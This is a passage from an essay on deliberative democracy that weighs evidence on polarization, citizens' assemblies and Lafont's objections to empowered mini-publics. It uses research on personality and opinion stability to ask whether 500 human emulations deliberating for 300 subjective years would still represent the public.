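Silent members might also have moved because they wanted to fit in. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to push groups towards a more extreme version of what most members already thought. In Fishkin and colleagues' account of this "law of group polarization", a group that leans one way hears more arguments for that side, and its members compare themselves with one another and adjust their views to fit. The political theorist Lynn Sanders raised a separate worry about domination in *Against Deliberation* (1997), arguing that well-educated and socially advantaged people are more likely to be heard and believed, whatever the quality of their arguments.

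As precautions, organisers of deliberative polls assign people to groups at random, and moderators bring up arguments that nobody has raised. The last questionnaire is confidential, so nobody has to declare a final position in front of the others.

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn looked for three patterns in the small-group discussions of 21 deliberative polls. They treated each group's discussion of each issue as one case, which gave them 2,601 cases. In homogenization, the members' views move closer together. In polarization, the group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale. In domination, it moves towards the views that the advantaged members held at the start. They found no strong or regular tendency towards any of these. Views moved slightly closer together, but groups tended to move a little towards the middle and a little away from the advantaged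 members' original position.

This is good evidence against the crudest fears, but Sanders's worry is only partly about where the average ends up. If confident graduates choose the questions for the experts and decide which objections deserve an answer, they can shape the outcome without drawing the group towards their own starting position. Distortions can also cancel out in the average, as they could if advantaged members dominated a third of the groups and provoked a backlash in another third. Two of the four researchers, Fishkin and Luskin, had also spent years developing and running deliberative polls.

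Researchers outside Fishkin's team have reached similar conclusions about polarization. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) studied people randomly assigned to small groups to discuss the American federal budget, and the results did not fit Sunstein's law. In two Finnish experiments that Grönlund and Setälä describe in *Deliberative mini-publics*, even groups of like-minded people did not become more extreme when a trained moderator enforced rules of discussion. The evidence from outside such settings is less reassuring. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers on deliberation and polarization, about half of which reported that polarization increased and half that it decreased.

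So the moderators and the rules seem to matter a good deal. The participants were also strangers who would go home within days, so they had less reason to please one another than people who expected to live together for centuries would.

### Assemblies and referendums

A few governments have asked a citizens' assembly for a recommendation and then put the issue to a referendum, so we can directly compare a sample changed by deliberation with the public. Grönlund and Setälä describe a citizens' assembly as a mini-public that typically has 50 to 160 members and meets for 20 to 30 days over a series of weekends. That is about ten times as long as a deliberative poll.

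| Proposal | Assembly in favour | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia: single transferable vote (2004; referendum 2005) | 95% (146 to 7) | 57.7% |
| Ontario: mixed-member proportional voting (2007; referendum 2007) | 92% (94 to 8) | 36.9% |
| Ireland: same-sex marriage (2013; referendum 2015) | 79% | 62.1% |
| Ireland: abortion (2017; referendum 2018) | 64% | 66.4% |
| Ireland: wider definition of the family (2021; referendum 2024) | Large majority | 32.3% |
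| Ireland: new clause on care (2021; referendum 2024) | Large majority | 26.1% |

The assemblies in the two Canadian provinces had to decide whether to replace the existing voting system, and both recommended a more proportional one. In British Columbia, a clear majority of voters agreed, but the proposal failed because the government had set a threshold of 60 percent. Ontario's voters rejected their assembly's plan by a wide margin.

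These gaps do not show the effect of deliberation alone. Members of the Canadian assemblies had spent months learning about voting systems and designing a new one, and people tend to vote for something they have designed. Organisers had also drawn them from people who said they were willing to serve. Voters could only accept or reject a finished proposal, and many knew little about it.

The Irish body that recommended same-sex marriage had 66 citizens, 33 politicians from parliament or Northern Irish parties, and a chair, so it was not a pure sample of the public. The referendum came two years after its vote, following public debate and a national campaign.

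How closely the assembly's abortion vote matches the referendum depends on which questions we compare. The match is nearly perfect if we use the 64 percent of assembly members who wanted abortion to be available without restriction as to reason. But voters were asked something different, whether to replace the constitutional ban with a clause that let parliament legislate. The assembly's vote on whether to keep the ban exactly as it was is arguably closer to that question. In that vote 87 percent of members said no, about 21 points more than the share of voters who backed replacing the ban.

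The questions also differed in 2024. The assembly had wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. The government's amendment covered only care within families and said the state would "strive" to support it. Some people who would have voted for the assembly's version may have disliked the government's. The government's proposal on the family would have recognised "durable relationships" outside marriage, and campaigners argued over how courts would interpret that phrase.

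British Columbia also shows that such a gap can widen without further deliberation by the sample. In 2009, years after the assembly had disbanded, the province held a second referendum on the same voting system, with a reworded question and public money for campaigns on both sides. Only 39.1 percent of voters were in favour this time, so the gap between them and the assembly, which had backed the system with 95 percent support in 2004, grew from 38 points to 56.

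## The objection that a changed sample no longer speaks for the public

The people who voted 146 to 7 for a new voting system in British Columbia came from the same electorate that rejected it five years later, in 2009. A voter on the winning side that year could reasonably have asked whom those 146 people had been speaking for. Cristina Lafont's *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?* (2017) develops this kind of complaint into a general argument against "empowered" mini-publics, whose decisions take effect without needing citizens' approval in an election or referendum.

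### The mirror and the filter

The argument has five steps:

1. A mini-public has democratic standing because its members mirror the public. Good discussion isn't enough, since a panel of judges or scientists can have that too.
2. Its conclusions are better than those of an ordinary poll because deliberation filters out uninformed opinion.
3. The filter works by changing what members think. If it changed nothing, organisers might as well run an ordinary poll.
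4. Once members have changed their minds, their views no longer match the public's. The mirror claim was true at the start and is now false.
5. Anyone who presents the members' final views as the voice of the people is therefore guilty of usurpation, most clearly when the people are on record as disagreeing.

Lafont adds that this kind of usurpation is unusually hard to spot. When a party leader claims to speak for the people, everyone can see how little the leader resembles them. The members of a mini-public resembled the public at first, so fewer people will notice when they no longer do. The successors would be an extreme case, because they would still have the names and childhood memories of 500 ordinary adults.

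Lafont accepts that a well-run deliberative poll shows what most citizens would think if they were informed. But she holds that the right to rule belongs to the people as they are, so neither better sampling nor better deliberation can answer her argument. "Democracies are stuck with the people they have", she writes, and she counts a reform as democratic only if it persuades those people.

A supporter of empowered mini-publics could give up the claim that the members mirror the public and rely on the quality of their decisions. Lafont replies that there would then be no reason to draw the members from the public. Experts might decide better, as might a group that included some foreigners or left out anybody with a stake in the result. The same reasoning counts against elections, in which millions of people vote without any filter. If only quality mattered, the organisers of the 300-year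 project could have copied 500 philosophers, or the 500 most patient people they could find. They drew lots because they thought likeness to the public mattered, so they would have to explain what likeness was left after three centuries.

According to Lafont, the political theorist John Parkinson made a related point in 2006, that participants who have studied and debated an issue are more like experts on it than like ordinary citizens. Defenders of mini-publics answer that anyone can become well informed by reading or taking a class, and we still consider such people ordinary citizens. That seems right for a deliberative poll, since people don't become experts on pensions in a weekend. Parkinson's point is stronger against an assembly whose members spent months designing a voting system.

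The fourth step is the most open to attack. Lafont takes the mirror claim to cover people's interests and values as well as their opinions on policy, and people can change an opinion without changing their values. The Japanese participants who turned against funded pensions may have wanted a secure old age all along, and learned only at the event which scheme put it at risk. In that case they still mirrored the public in the respect that probably matters most. This defence assumes that the members' values don't change, which is reasonable over a weekend but much riskier over 300 years.

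### Two polls and a jury

Lafont quotes Fishkin's admission that a deliberative poll leaves the rest of the population largely untouched and calls this the problem, but Fishkin replied in 2020 that it is the solution. A government that wants to know what the public thinks before making a collective decision can consult an ordinary poll or a deliberative one. Both use random samples, and most citizens take part in neither. The ordinary poll mostly records people's impressions of headlines, while the deliberative poll records what they think once they understand the choice. Fishkin asks which majority a democratic government should follow. He compares the choice to a jury voting before and after a trial, where nobody would convict or acquit on the first vote.

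The jury comparison supports the filter claim, which Lafont doesn't deny. We prefer the second vote because the jurors have heard the evidence by then. But a jury's authority comes from the law, which gives it one case to decide, and not from thinking as the public thinks. Courts exclude jurors who seem biased even though this makes the jury less like the public.

Fishkin's question about the two polls is harder to dismiss. One answer is that a government can often wait before following either poll, publish the arguments and see whether the public changes its mind. Much of what Lafont proposes would work like this. A minority could press the majority to think again by pointing to a mini-public that came to share the minority's view. If a mini-public confirmed what most people already wanted, politicians could no longer dismiss the demand as ignorant. Mini-publics could also alert people to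 issues on which they have no opinion yet, such as gene editing. Settling other star systems would be another such issue.

Fishkin also denies that citizens who accept a mini-public's conclusions must do so blindly. Organisers can publish the reasons for a change of opinion, as they could in Japan, where the main reason was investment risk. He cites John Stuart Mill's picture of a good parliament, in which every citizen can find someone who puts their case at least as well as they could themselves. Opponents then test that case in open debate, and those who lose can see that the majority rejected it for what it thought were better reasons. Lafont agrees that citizens can check published reasons, but says that those who do so are trusting themselves rather than the mini-public. So she and Fishkin disagree only about citizens who haven't read the reasons or aren't convinced by them.

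Fishkin's most ambitious reply is to have nearly everyone deliberate. In 2004, he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay citizens to deliberate near their homes. Each gathering would bring together about 500 people and follow the format of a deliberative poll. To cut the cost, Fishkin's team has been developing an automated moderator for online groups. If nearly everyone took part, the public itself would have deliberated, and Fishkin says that deliberative polls would then be unnecessary. Of all the replies to Lafont, this one comes closest to what she asks for, but no country has yet held a Deliberation Day.

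### An outsider's chance of agreeing

Lafont has a separate argument that would apply even if nobody in the sample had changed their mind. Suppose the sample is perfect and 350 of the 500 successors end up against settling the stars. Clara, who was not in the sample, wonders whether to adopt their conclusion. She knows that the other 150 looked at the same evidence for just as long and disagreed. A good sample contains every outlook in the country, so it mirrors the people as a whole but can't mirror each person. Lafont gives the example of someone who trusts the charity Oxfam on poverty and so can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. Before Clara can trust the majority, she needs to know whether it took the side she would have taken.

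Lafont goes further in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) and says that outsiders have no more reason to think the majority shares their values than to think the minority does. As a claim about probability, this is too strong. If a fair sample divides 350 to 150, about 70 percent of the public would probably side with the majority after the same deliberation. A citizen who knew nothing about herself could put her own chance of siding with the majority at 70 percent.

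But Clara knows some things about herself. Suppose she belongs to a religious minority, and only 8 of the 40 successors who started with the same faith are in the majority. Her chance then looks more like 20 percent, give or take about 12 points because the group is small. If organisers published breakdowns like this for many groups, outsiders would have some reason to expect agreement or disagreement. But they would be following the members who resembled them, and the whole sample's verdict would hardly matter.

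### Reasons to defer

Lafont rejects what she calls blind deference. Her critics understood the phrase in several ways, and in her reply she distinguished three of them.

| Kind of blindness | What the person deferring lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Any reason to expect decisions that fit their own interests, values and aims | Choosing between candidates by tossing a coin |
| Reflective | Any reason at all to pick this decision-maker | Obeying whoever spoke last |
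| Informational | Knowledge of the issue | Leaving a technical question to a group that shares one's aims |

Lafont objects only to politically blind deference. Someone who knows nothing about fishing quotas can follow the advice of an environmental group whose aims they share, and she sees nothing undemocratic in that. She calls deference blind only when a person has no reason at all to expect agreement. Even a weak reason keeps it from being blind, as when people vote for a candidate they are not very excited about.

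The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2020) argues in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* that most real deference falls between those extremes. Passengers on a sinking ship obey the captain partly because an orderly evacuation is safer. Patients follow a doctor's advice because the doctor is probably right. Citizens might defer to a deliberative poll for similar reasons, treating its members as better-informed versions of themselves. Goodin's example is a 1999 poll in Australia on how to choose a president if the country became a republic. Many participants arrived wanting a direct election and left preferring a vote by two-thirds of Parliament. They had realised that only the parties could pay for a national campaign, which made it more likely that a party politician would win a direct election. A television viewer who heard this reasoning could sensibly change their mind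 too.

Goodin also imagines a citizen who accepts majority decisions because of a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives people what they want more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that this citizen isn't deferring blindly. That concession extends to samples, because Clara could use the same reasoning about one. If she knew nothing that set her apart from the public, siding with the majority of successors would give her the best chance of reaching the view her own reflection would have led her to. Lafont's second argument would then apply mainly to people who have grounds to think they are unusual.

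Lafont objects when people defer to a majority because it is likely to be correct. Correct decisions might conflict with everything a person values, and she thinks people can obey such decisions but can't make them their own. Suppose a majority concludes that editing the genes of human embryos is permissible. Its reason might be that the technique is harmless, that the benefits outweigh the risks, or that utilitarianism is true. Each reason would commit people to different conclusions about other questions. A citizen who hears only the verdict can't tell which of their other beliefs have to change, so they can't fit the verdict in with the rest of what they think.

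The political scientist Jane Mansbridge prefers to ask how much deference an institution requires, how people came to accept it, and what ways they still have to challenge it. Citizens may choose to let a court or a majority decide, knowing that they will sometimes dislike the result. In her view, their deference isn't blind because they chose it. Lafont replies that people can freely choose to defer blindly. She says citizens who hand every decision to a dictator do not live in a democracy, even if they could take the power back later.

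Bächtiger and Goldberg, in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, propose "semi-blind deference". If 70 percent of a mini-public backs what a citizen was already inclined to think, the citizen can accept the recommendation without more research. If the recommendation contradicts the citizen's opinion, the citizen should consult other sources and find out why the members decided as they did. A vote of 52 percent is mainly a sign that the issue deserves attention.

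Lafont finds this advice sensible and says that none of it involves blind deference in her sense. She worries about citizens with no opinion who vote as a mini-public recommends without looking at its reasons. Enough of these voters could raise support for a policy from 65 to 80 percent and make it look far more popular than it is. But Bächtiger and Goldberg think a public-spirited citizen who has no view may follow a mini-public almost blindly, unless its recommendation is surprising.

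*The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), by Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati, argues against a larger proposal, that people chosen by lot should take over lawmaking from elected politicians. Accountability is a main issue in this debate, since voters can remove a politician but not someone chosen by lot. Defenders of powerful mini-publics reply that a lottery doesn't rule out accountability. Ancient Athens chose many of its magistrates by lot, watched them closely and made them account for their conduct when they left office. Members of a modern mini-public also go home afterwards and live under the rules they made, which gives them a reason to stay in touch with everyone else. The successors have no such reason, because their home is the virtual world and their originals may be the ones who live with the result.

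### What outsiders accept

James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien surveyed members of the public about citizens' assemblies. As Lafont describes their results, respondents who saw the participants as "like me" were more willing to accept an assembly's overall outcome, even after accounting for whether they liked that outcome. General goodwill could partly explain this, since people who approve of assemblies may also be quicker to see the members as similar to themselves. Respondents also wanted enough members who shared whichever trait mattered most for the issue, as well as members from the opposing camp. Lafont takes this as a sign that people don't see someone as a representative just because that person is an ordinary citizen.

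In 2022, Luxembourg's government set up a citizens' assembly on climate policy. In *Fair Enough?*, Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2024) used a survey experiment to test whether facts about the assembly's members affected people's willingness to accept its proposals. They gave each respondent one of six true descriptions of the membership, or no description. One reported that foreign residents had their fair share of seats, and the other five reported imbalances, such as too many graduates or too many people with pro-climate views.

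On average the descriptions made no significant difference. Willingness was 6.2 among people who learned nothing about the members and 6.3 among those who read about the fair share for foreigners. But among people who had been neutral or negative about the assembly in an earlier survey, reading about fair representation raised willingness from 5.9 to 6.4. Among those who had been positive, willingness fell when they learned that less educated people were under-represented, or that government supporters or pro-climate people were over-represented. Each of these four effects is weak evidence alone, but chance would produce fewer than one on average in the 12 comparisons made, so the pattern is probably real.

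Paulis and colleagues asked people whether they would accept the assembly's decisions before it had made any proposals. The average answer was slightly favourable, which suggests that a fair number of people are comfortable with something close to blind deference, at least in a survey. They might feel differently about an actual proposal, since earlier research found that people judge mini-publics mainly by whether they like the recommendations.

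The most direct evidence on what makes someone a good representative comes from two British experiments in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026). Respondents saw pairs of invented candidates for an assembly and chose the one who would represent them better. The researchers varied the candidates' age, gender, education, region and other traits at random to measure how much a mismatch on each trait reduced a candidate's chances. In the first experiment, with 1,151 respondents, a mismatch in party mattered most when the assembly had a general purpose. When the assembly was about climate change, respondents saw the candidates' level of concern about the climate but not their party, and a mismatch in concern mattered most. In the second experiment, 576 respondents saw both, and party mattered most and climate concern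 second, ahead of every demographic trait. One respondent did not care about a representative's background, "just whether they agree with my views".

Organisers usually balance a mini-public by demographic traits, which doesn't guarantee a balance of views. Kalayci and colleagues simulated 250 panels of 40 people drawn from their respondents. With demographic quotas, about four members of a typical panel would have needed a different level of climate concern for the panel to match the whole group. A simple random draw did no worse. Adding party quotas to the demographic ones barely helped, but quotas for climate concern itself reduced the mismatch to between one and two members.

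These results are a problem for anyone who argues that members represent the public because they resemble it. Deliberation doesn't change a member's age or region, but it does change their views on the issue, and those views are among the things outsiders care about most. But when Kalayci and colleagues asked what else would help to measure representation, the most common suggestions were qualities such as listening and openness, which a good deliberator might gain. The candidates in these experiments also all had fixed views, so nobody judged a candidate who had once agreed with them and could explain why they had changed their mind. Lafont adds that such surveys measure what people accept, which is a separate question from what they ought to accept.

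### Following the successors' reasons

Lafont's first argument fits the 300-year case better than it fits the deliberative polls she wrote about. If support for settling the stars fell from 60 to 30 percent among the successors but stayed at 60 percent among the public, it would be wrong to call the 30 percent figure the voice of the people. Parkinson's point would also no longer be an exaggeration, since 300 years is long enough to complete a hundred three-year degrees.

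Fishkin's question about the two polls is much less urgent for the long reflection. A government dealing with pensions has to act soon, so it may have to choose between an uninformed majority and an informed sample. The long reflection has no such deadline, so the public can treat the successors' report as the start of its own debate. Deliberation Day can't give the public the same experience as the successors, because living people don't have 300 years to deliberate.

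The answer to this objection therefore depends mostly on Fishkin's claim that outsiders can follow the reasons. They couldn't read the whole record. If each successor wrote one page a week, the record would reach 7.8 million pages, which would take more than 210 years to read at 100 pages a day. But outsiders may not need to read it all, because a reason that is hard to find can still be easy to explain. Suppose the successors turned against settlement mainly because colonists 50 light years away could not get a reply from Earth in less than a century, so nobody here could stop them from setting up a slave state. A newspaper article could explain that argument. It would resemble the point about investment risk in Japan, and outsiders who found it convincing would not be deferring to anyone.

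Other reasons might take much longer to follow. A case against settlement could depend on a theory of which lives are worth creating, with hundreds of steps and a specialist literature behind each. If a careful reader had a 99 percent chance of judging each step correctly, and the steps were independent, the chance of judging them all correctly would be about 90 percent for 10 steps, 37 percent for 100 and less than 1 percent for 500. A determined group of scholars would do better than this because they can go back and check one another's work, but a member of the public with only an evening to spend would probably do worse.

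Some reasons might come from experience. The successors could report that they had lived under six constitutions and that the one they expected to like best made them miserable within 40 years. Outsiders would understand this but would have to take the successors' word for what it was like, and might wonder whether living people would react the same way. The hardest reasons to explain would be those based on concerns that the successors had developed along the way and that no living person shares. A translation into ordinary language might leave out what the successors found convincing. Lafont's point about gene editing would then apply, because people would have a verdict without knowing what else it committed them to.

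The successors could slow down to normal speed afterwards and spend years teaching. That would help, but a person with 300 years' practice in arguing might be able to persuade a layperson of almost anything, so the public's agreement would be weak evidence that it had understood. The best protection is probably an opponent of equal skill. If 150 successors still favoured settlement, each side could expose the other's tricks, much as in Mill's parliament, and a citizen who leaned towards settlement could watch someone defend that view well. If all 500 had come to agree, none of them could argue the other side with conviction.

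Patients in Goodin's example can trust a doctor without following the medicine, partly because they can see whether other patients recover. The successors could likewise earn some trust by making predictions that came true or solving problems whose solutions others could check. That would be evidence of their intelligence, but Clara doubts that they still care about what she cares about. Under Bächtiger and Goldberg's rules, most people would have to study the reasons themselves, because the successors' recommendation contradicts what the majority thinks, and they may be unable to do so. Mansbridge's approach would let the public agree in advance to accept the result, as long as it could still challenge the decision later. A pension scheme easily meets that condition because a later parliament can repeal it, but nobody can call back the first ships once they have left for other stars at close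 to the speed of light.

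## How much one person might change over centuries

Clara doubts that the successors still care about the things she cares about. Her doubt is hard to settle because nobody knows how much a person would change over 300 years. No one has lived even half that long, and the longest studies of individuals cover about 60 years. Any forecast about the successors has to extrapolate far beyond those studies, but the studies do show how much people change in an ordinary lifetime and give some clues about what keeps people the same.

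### Personality from 14 to 77

Around 1950, Scottish teachers rated 1,208 pupils, aged about 14, on self-confidence, perseverance, stability of moods, conscientiousness, originality and desire to excel. More than 60 years later, researchers traced the survivors, and 174 of them agreed to take part again. They rated themselves on the same six characteristics, and each asked someone who knew them well to rate them too.

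*Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) compared the two sets of ratings using correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that people had kept the same positions relative to one another, and 0 would mean that the teachers' ratings didn't help predict the later ones. None of the six characteristics had a significant positive correlation. The highest, for stability of moods, was 0.12.

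People had probably changed less than this suggests, because the ratings were crude. Even at 77, participants' self-ratings correlated at only 0.26 to 0.48 with ratings from people who knew them well. If the teachers were about as accurate as these friends and relatives, an unchanged trait would have shown a correlation in that range rather than 1. A statistical model that allowed for differences between raters put stability at 0.26 for moods and 0.22 for conscientiousness, though the second figure narrowly missed significance. It gave no clear evidence of stability for the other four traits.

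Fourteen-year-olds also have a lot of growing up to do, whereas the 500 people in the sample are adults. In several other long studies listed by Harris and colleagues, the correlations tend to be higher when people were older at the start and the gap between measurements was shorter.

| Group | Age at start | Age at end | Correlations for different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish pupils (allowing for raters) | 14 | 77 | −0.16 to 0.26 |
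| Hawaiian schoolchildren | 6 to 12 | About 50 | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| Harvard graduates | 22 | 67 | 0.19 to 0.38 |
| Middle-aged men | About 47 | 77 | 0.28 to 0.74 |

Intelligence seems to be more stable than character. Deary and Brett (2015), in *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age*, tested 131 of the Scottish participants at age 77 and found that their scores on a reading test correlated at 0.72 with their scores on an intelligence test at age 11. A successor might therefore rank about as high in intelligence as the original but have a very different temperament.

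Like Kendall's tau, a correlation doesn't measure a change that everyone shares. An American study followed people from age 16 to 66 and found that their rankings on personality traits stayed fairly consistent, according to Neuroscience News' *16 Going On 66*. But on average, they became more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable. The successors could likewise keep their rankings while becoming, as a group, more patient than the public.

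Personality traits also differ from values. A conscientious person can work hard for a church or for its abolition, and might do both in one lifetime without becoming less conscientious. Correlations are especially uninformative about values that nearly everyone holds. Almost all parents want their children to live, so there is hardly any variation for a study to measure, and a correlation could be close to zero even if nobody had changed. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether the most widely shared values are the most durable, though they may well be.

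### Small changes over 300 years

Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.99 from one year to the next. The person's friends would hardly notice any change. If the yearly changes accumulate and don't depend on earlier changes, the trait's correlation with its starting point after n years is 0.99ⁿ.

| Year-to-year correlation | After 10 years | After 63 years | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
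| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that their starting scores account for. After 300 years, that share is 55 percent if the yearly correlation is 0.999 and about 0.25 percent if it is 0.99. So a difference too small for any existing study to measure reliably could determine whether a successor keeps most of the original's character or almost none.

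The long studies seem to fit the first two rows better than the last. A correlation of 0.26 over 63 years works out at about 0.98 a year, and the most stable scale among the middle-aged men had a correlation of 0.74 over 30 years, or 0.99 a year. These yearly figures are probably too low, because errors in the ratings reduce the correlations. The formula also assumes that people stay as different from one another as they were at the start. If they kept drifting apart, a first-year correlation of 0.99 would fall only to about 0.38 after 300 years, although each person would have moved further from their own starting point.

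A more important assumption is that everything about a person can drift. Suppose instead that half of the variation in a trait comes from something fixed in each person, and only the other half drifts, with a yearly correlation of 0.98. The correlation after n years is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ. After one year it is 0.99, the same as if everything drifted. After ten years it is 0.91 instead of 0.90, and after 30 years 0.77 instead of 0.74. But it never falls below 0.5, so after 300 years it is about 0.50 instead of 0.05. Someone with ten years of data could not tell whether part of the trait was fixed.

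The fixed half could include the lasting effects of childhood, which an emulation would keep. It could also include the influence of genes on the brain throughout life, which an emulation would keep only if that influence were simulated. But some of what looks fixed may just reflect stable circumstances, such as having the same town, job and spouse for decades, and an emulation would leave those behind on its first day.

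### Answers that return to a baseline

Opinions are closer than personality traits to what the successors have to decide, and most adults' opinions seem to have a level to which they return. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of American adults three times over four years. They compared two models of how a person answers the same question each time:

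Active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

Settled dispositions: answer now = personal baseline + temporary influences

If people actively update their views, their second answer should predict the third better than the first does, because it reflects whatever changed their minds in between. If they have settled dispositions, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey estimated a weight, φ, for the second answer, leaving 1 − φ for the first. A φ of 0.5 means that changes don't last, and a φ close to 1 means that they do.

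For most of the 183 items, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 40 percent of items showed no evidence of lasting change. One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257 should have given the new answer again at the third interview. In fact 147 did, about 18 more than expected, and that excess is less than 1 percent of the sample.

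The same researchers, Vaisey and Kiley, later reanalysed the data with a different method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021). A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71 percent of 536 tests, and a model of active updating fitted better in 16 percent. The rest were inconclusive.

Even so, change that is barely visible over four years can add up to a lot over 300. If a random 1 percent of people made a lasting change on some question every two years, about 2 percent would have changed after four years, and 78 percent would have changed at least once after 300. At a tenth of that rate, 14 percent would have changed after 300 years, but the rate would be hard to distinguish from zero in a four-year survey.

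Longer studies suggest that people's political views are mostly but not completely stable. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Contrary to folk wisdom, political beliefs stable over time*, researchers who surveyed one group of Americans repeatedly until 1997 found that three-quarters had stable politics, about 20 percent became more conservative, and about 5 percent moved the other way. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, drew on six long-running panels and disputes the view that lasting change is rare after people's early years. Such change often follows a major life transition, which waking up as an emulation would certainly be. Short surveys may miss this change because few people go through a major transition in any given four years.

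Age also matters. Krosnick and Alwin used American election surveys in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* and found that people's attitudes are easiest to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, after which susceptibility drops sharply and stays low. Kiley and Vaisey found this pattern only for some questions. On whether most people can be trusted, for instance, all the evidence of lasting change came from people aged 30 or under. A successor copied from a 19-year-old might therefore end up much further from the original than one copied from a 60-year-old, unless centuries of new experience narrowed the difference.

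### Dispositions or surroundings

The participants in America in One Room went most of the way back to their old policy views within ten months. Their dispositions may have been settled, so that the weekend changed their views only temporarily. Or they may have gone back because they returned home to the same friends, families and favourite news sources.

The two readings predict different results for the emulations. Suppose 60 percent of them initially favour settling other star systems, and the first few years of discussion cut this to 30 percent. If people's dispositions caused the reversion in the American poll, support should climb back towards 60 percent even in a sealed virtual world, because the emulations would still have those dispositions. If people's home surroundings caused it, support might stay at 30 percent or change with life in the new world, because the emulations would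 no longer be in those surroundings.

Strong dispositions would help keep the successors' views close to the public's, but after 300 years the organisers might get roughly the answer that an ordinary poll could have given them on the first day. However, few people can have much of a baseline view on settling the stars, because hardly anyone has thought about it. Dispositions are more likely to matter for questions about gender, race and family, on which Kiley and Vaisey found that most adults already had stable views.

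Their surveys can't show which of the two readings is right, because most people's surroundings hardly change in four years. The data would look the same whether a person's baseline was entirely internal or came from a spouse who argues the same way every evening. Vaisey and Kiley do offer some evidence for dispositions. They reason that new friends and similar local changes must permanently alter people's attitudes so rarely, if ever, that their method can't detect it on most issues. But they add that settled attitudes might still change durably if circumstances changed, and that it seems to be mainly major public events that have this effect.

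There is also evidence that changes last longer when a person's surroundings support them. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there who notice if they stop coming. In the 2021 analysis, half of the tests on religious behaviour favoured active updating. Opinions also change durably when their subject changes. For confidence in the people running the executive branch of the American government, φ was 0.95 in the group interviewed from 2008 to 2012, a period that included a change of president. It was 0.57 in the group interviewed from 2010 to 2014, when Barack Obama was president throughout. Almost everything a survey might cover, from the government to the neighbours, would be different or gone for an emulation.

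The best-known study of an immersive setting offers evidence of both change and stability. In the 1930s, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied students at Bennington College, a small women's college in rural Vermont. Most came from conservative families, but the teachers and older students were largely liberal, and many of the women became more liberal the longer they stayed. When researchers followed up in the 1960s and 1980s, most of the women had kept the politics they acquired at college. Henry and Sears (2009) cite this research among the evidence that party identification is one of the most stable attitudes in long-term surveys.

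A few years in a new community seem to have changed the Bennington students for life. This may be evidence that surroundings shape opinions, and the virtual world would be a far more isolated community than any college. But the students were at the age when attitudes change most easily, so they may have been forming their dispositions rather than abandoning them. Many also married liberal husbands and made liberal friends, who may have kept their views in place. The participants in the American poll were adults of all ages who went straight back to their old lives, so it isn't surprising that their new opinions lasted less well.

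Organisers of deliberative polls could test the two readings by comparing participants who moved to a new town soon after the event with those who stayed. If surroundings caused the reversion, the movers should keep more of their new opinions, or at least adopt their new neighbours' opinions. The test would need a large poll, because if one in ten of the 523 people who completed the Dallas event had moved, there would be only about 52 movers to study.

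### Life without a body

An emulation would also lack some of the causes of change in human lives. Harris and colleagues suggest that physical and mental decline in old age may partly explain why their participants had changed so much. A simulated brain need not decline. An emulation wouldn't retire because of poor health or see many of its friends die of disease, and it might not feel that time was running out. If such experiences are part of why people become more conservative, emulations might not become more conservative, and after 300 years their politics could be more like those of someone who had stayed 40 throughout than those of an old person.

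The emulations would also lose touch with ordinary life. At 1,000 times human speed, even if the organisers let news in, a daily newspaper would arrive about once every 2.7 subjective years, or about 110 times in 300 years. The emulations wouldn't worry about rent, catch colds or sit in traffic. After those 300 years, a person copied at 40 would have spent only 12 percent of their life in the physical world. We would expect their concern for rent and traffic to fade even if nobody argued against it, much as people who emigrate stop following the local politics of their home town. This would be a kind of value drift, because forgetting what a problem feels like is not a good reason to think it unimportant.

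Nobody knows whether a human mind could stay sane for that long. The 500 would at least have company, unlike the resentful man in a box whom one of Christiano's readers imagined. Everyone would notice a sudden breakdown but might miss a slow one. If a successor became slightly more suspicious or more indifferent to suffering every decade, each step might look like an ordinary change of mind. The conclusions would then be useless, because they would reflect what the public would think if its judgement decayed for 300 years.

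Minds might also become rigid. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) argues that emulations would grow inflexible as they adapted to particular environments. He predicts that within "a subjective few centuries" they could no longer compete with younger emulations and would have to retire. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he put a useful career at "perhaps a subjective century". On either estimate, the successors could be past their best when they reported.

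Hanson bases his prediction on a general hypothesis about systems, not on damage to brain cells. The hypothesis, which he defends in *Why Does Software Rot?*, is that systems become more fragile and harder to readapt as they adapt to their circumstances. He sees this tendency in animal brains, software, product design and species. He distinguishes a system's content, which is easy to add or change without disturbing the rest, from its architecture, which is everything else. As more content comes to depend on an architecture, the architecture gets harder to change, until it is easier to start again.

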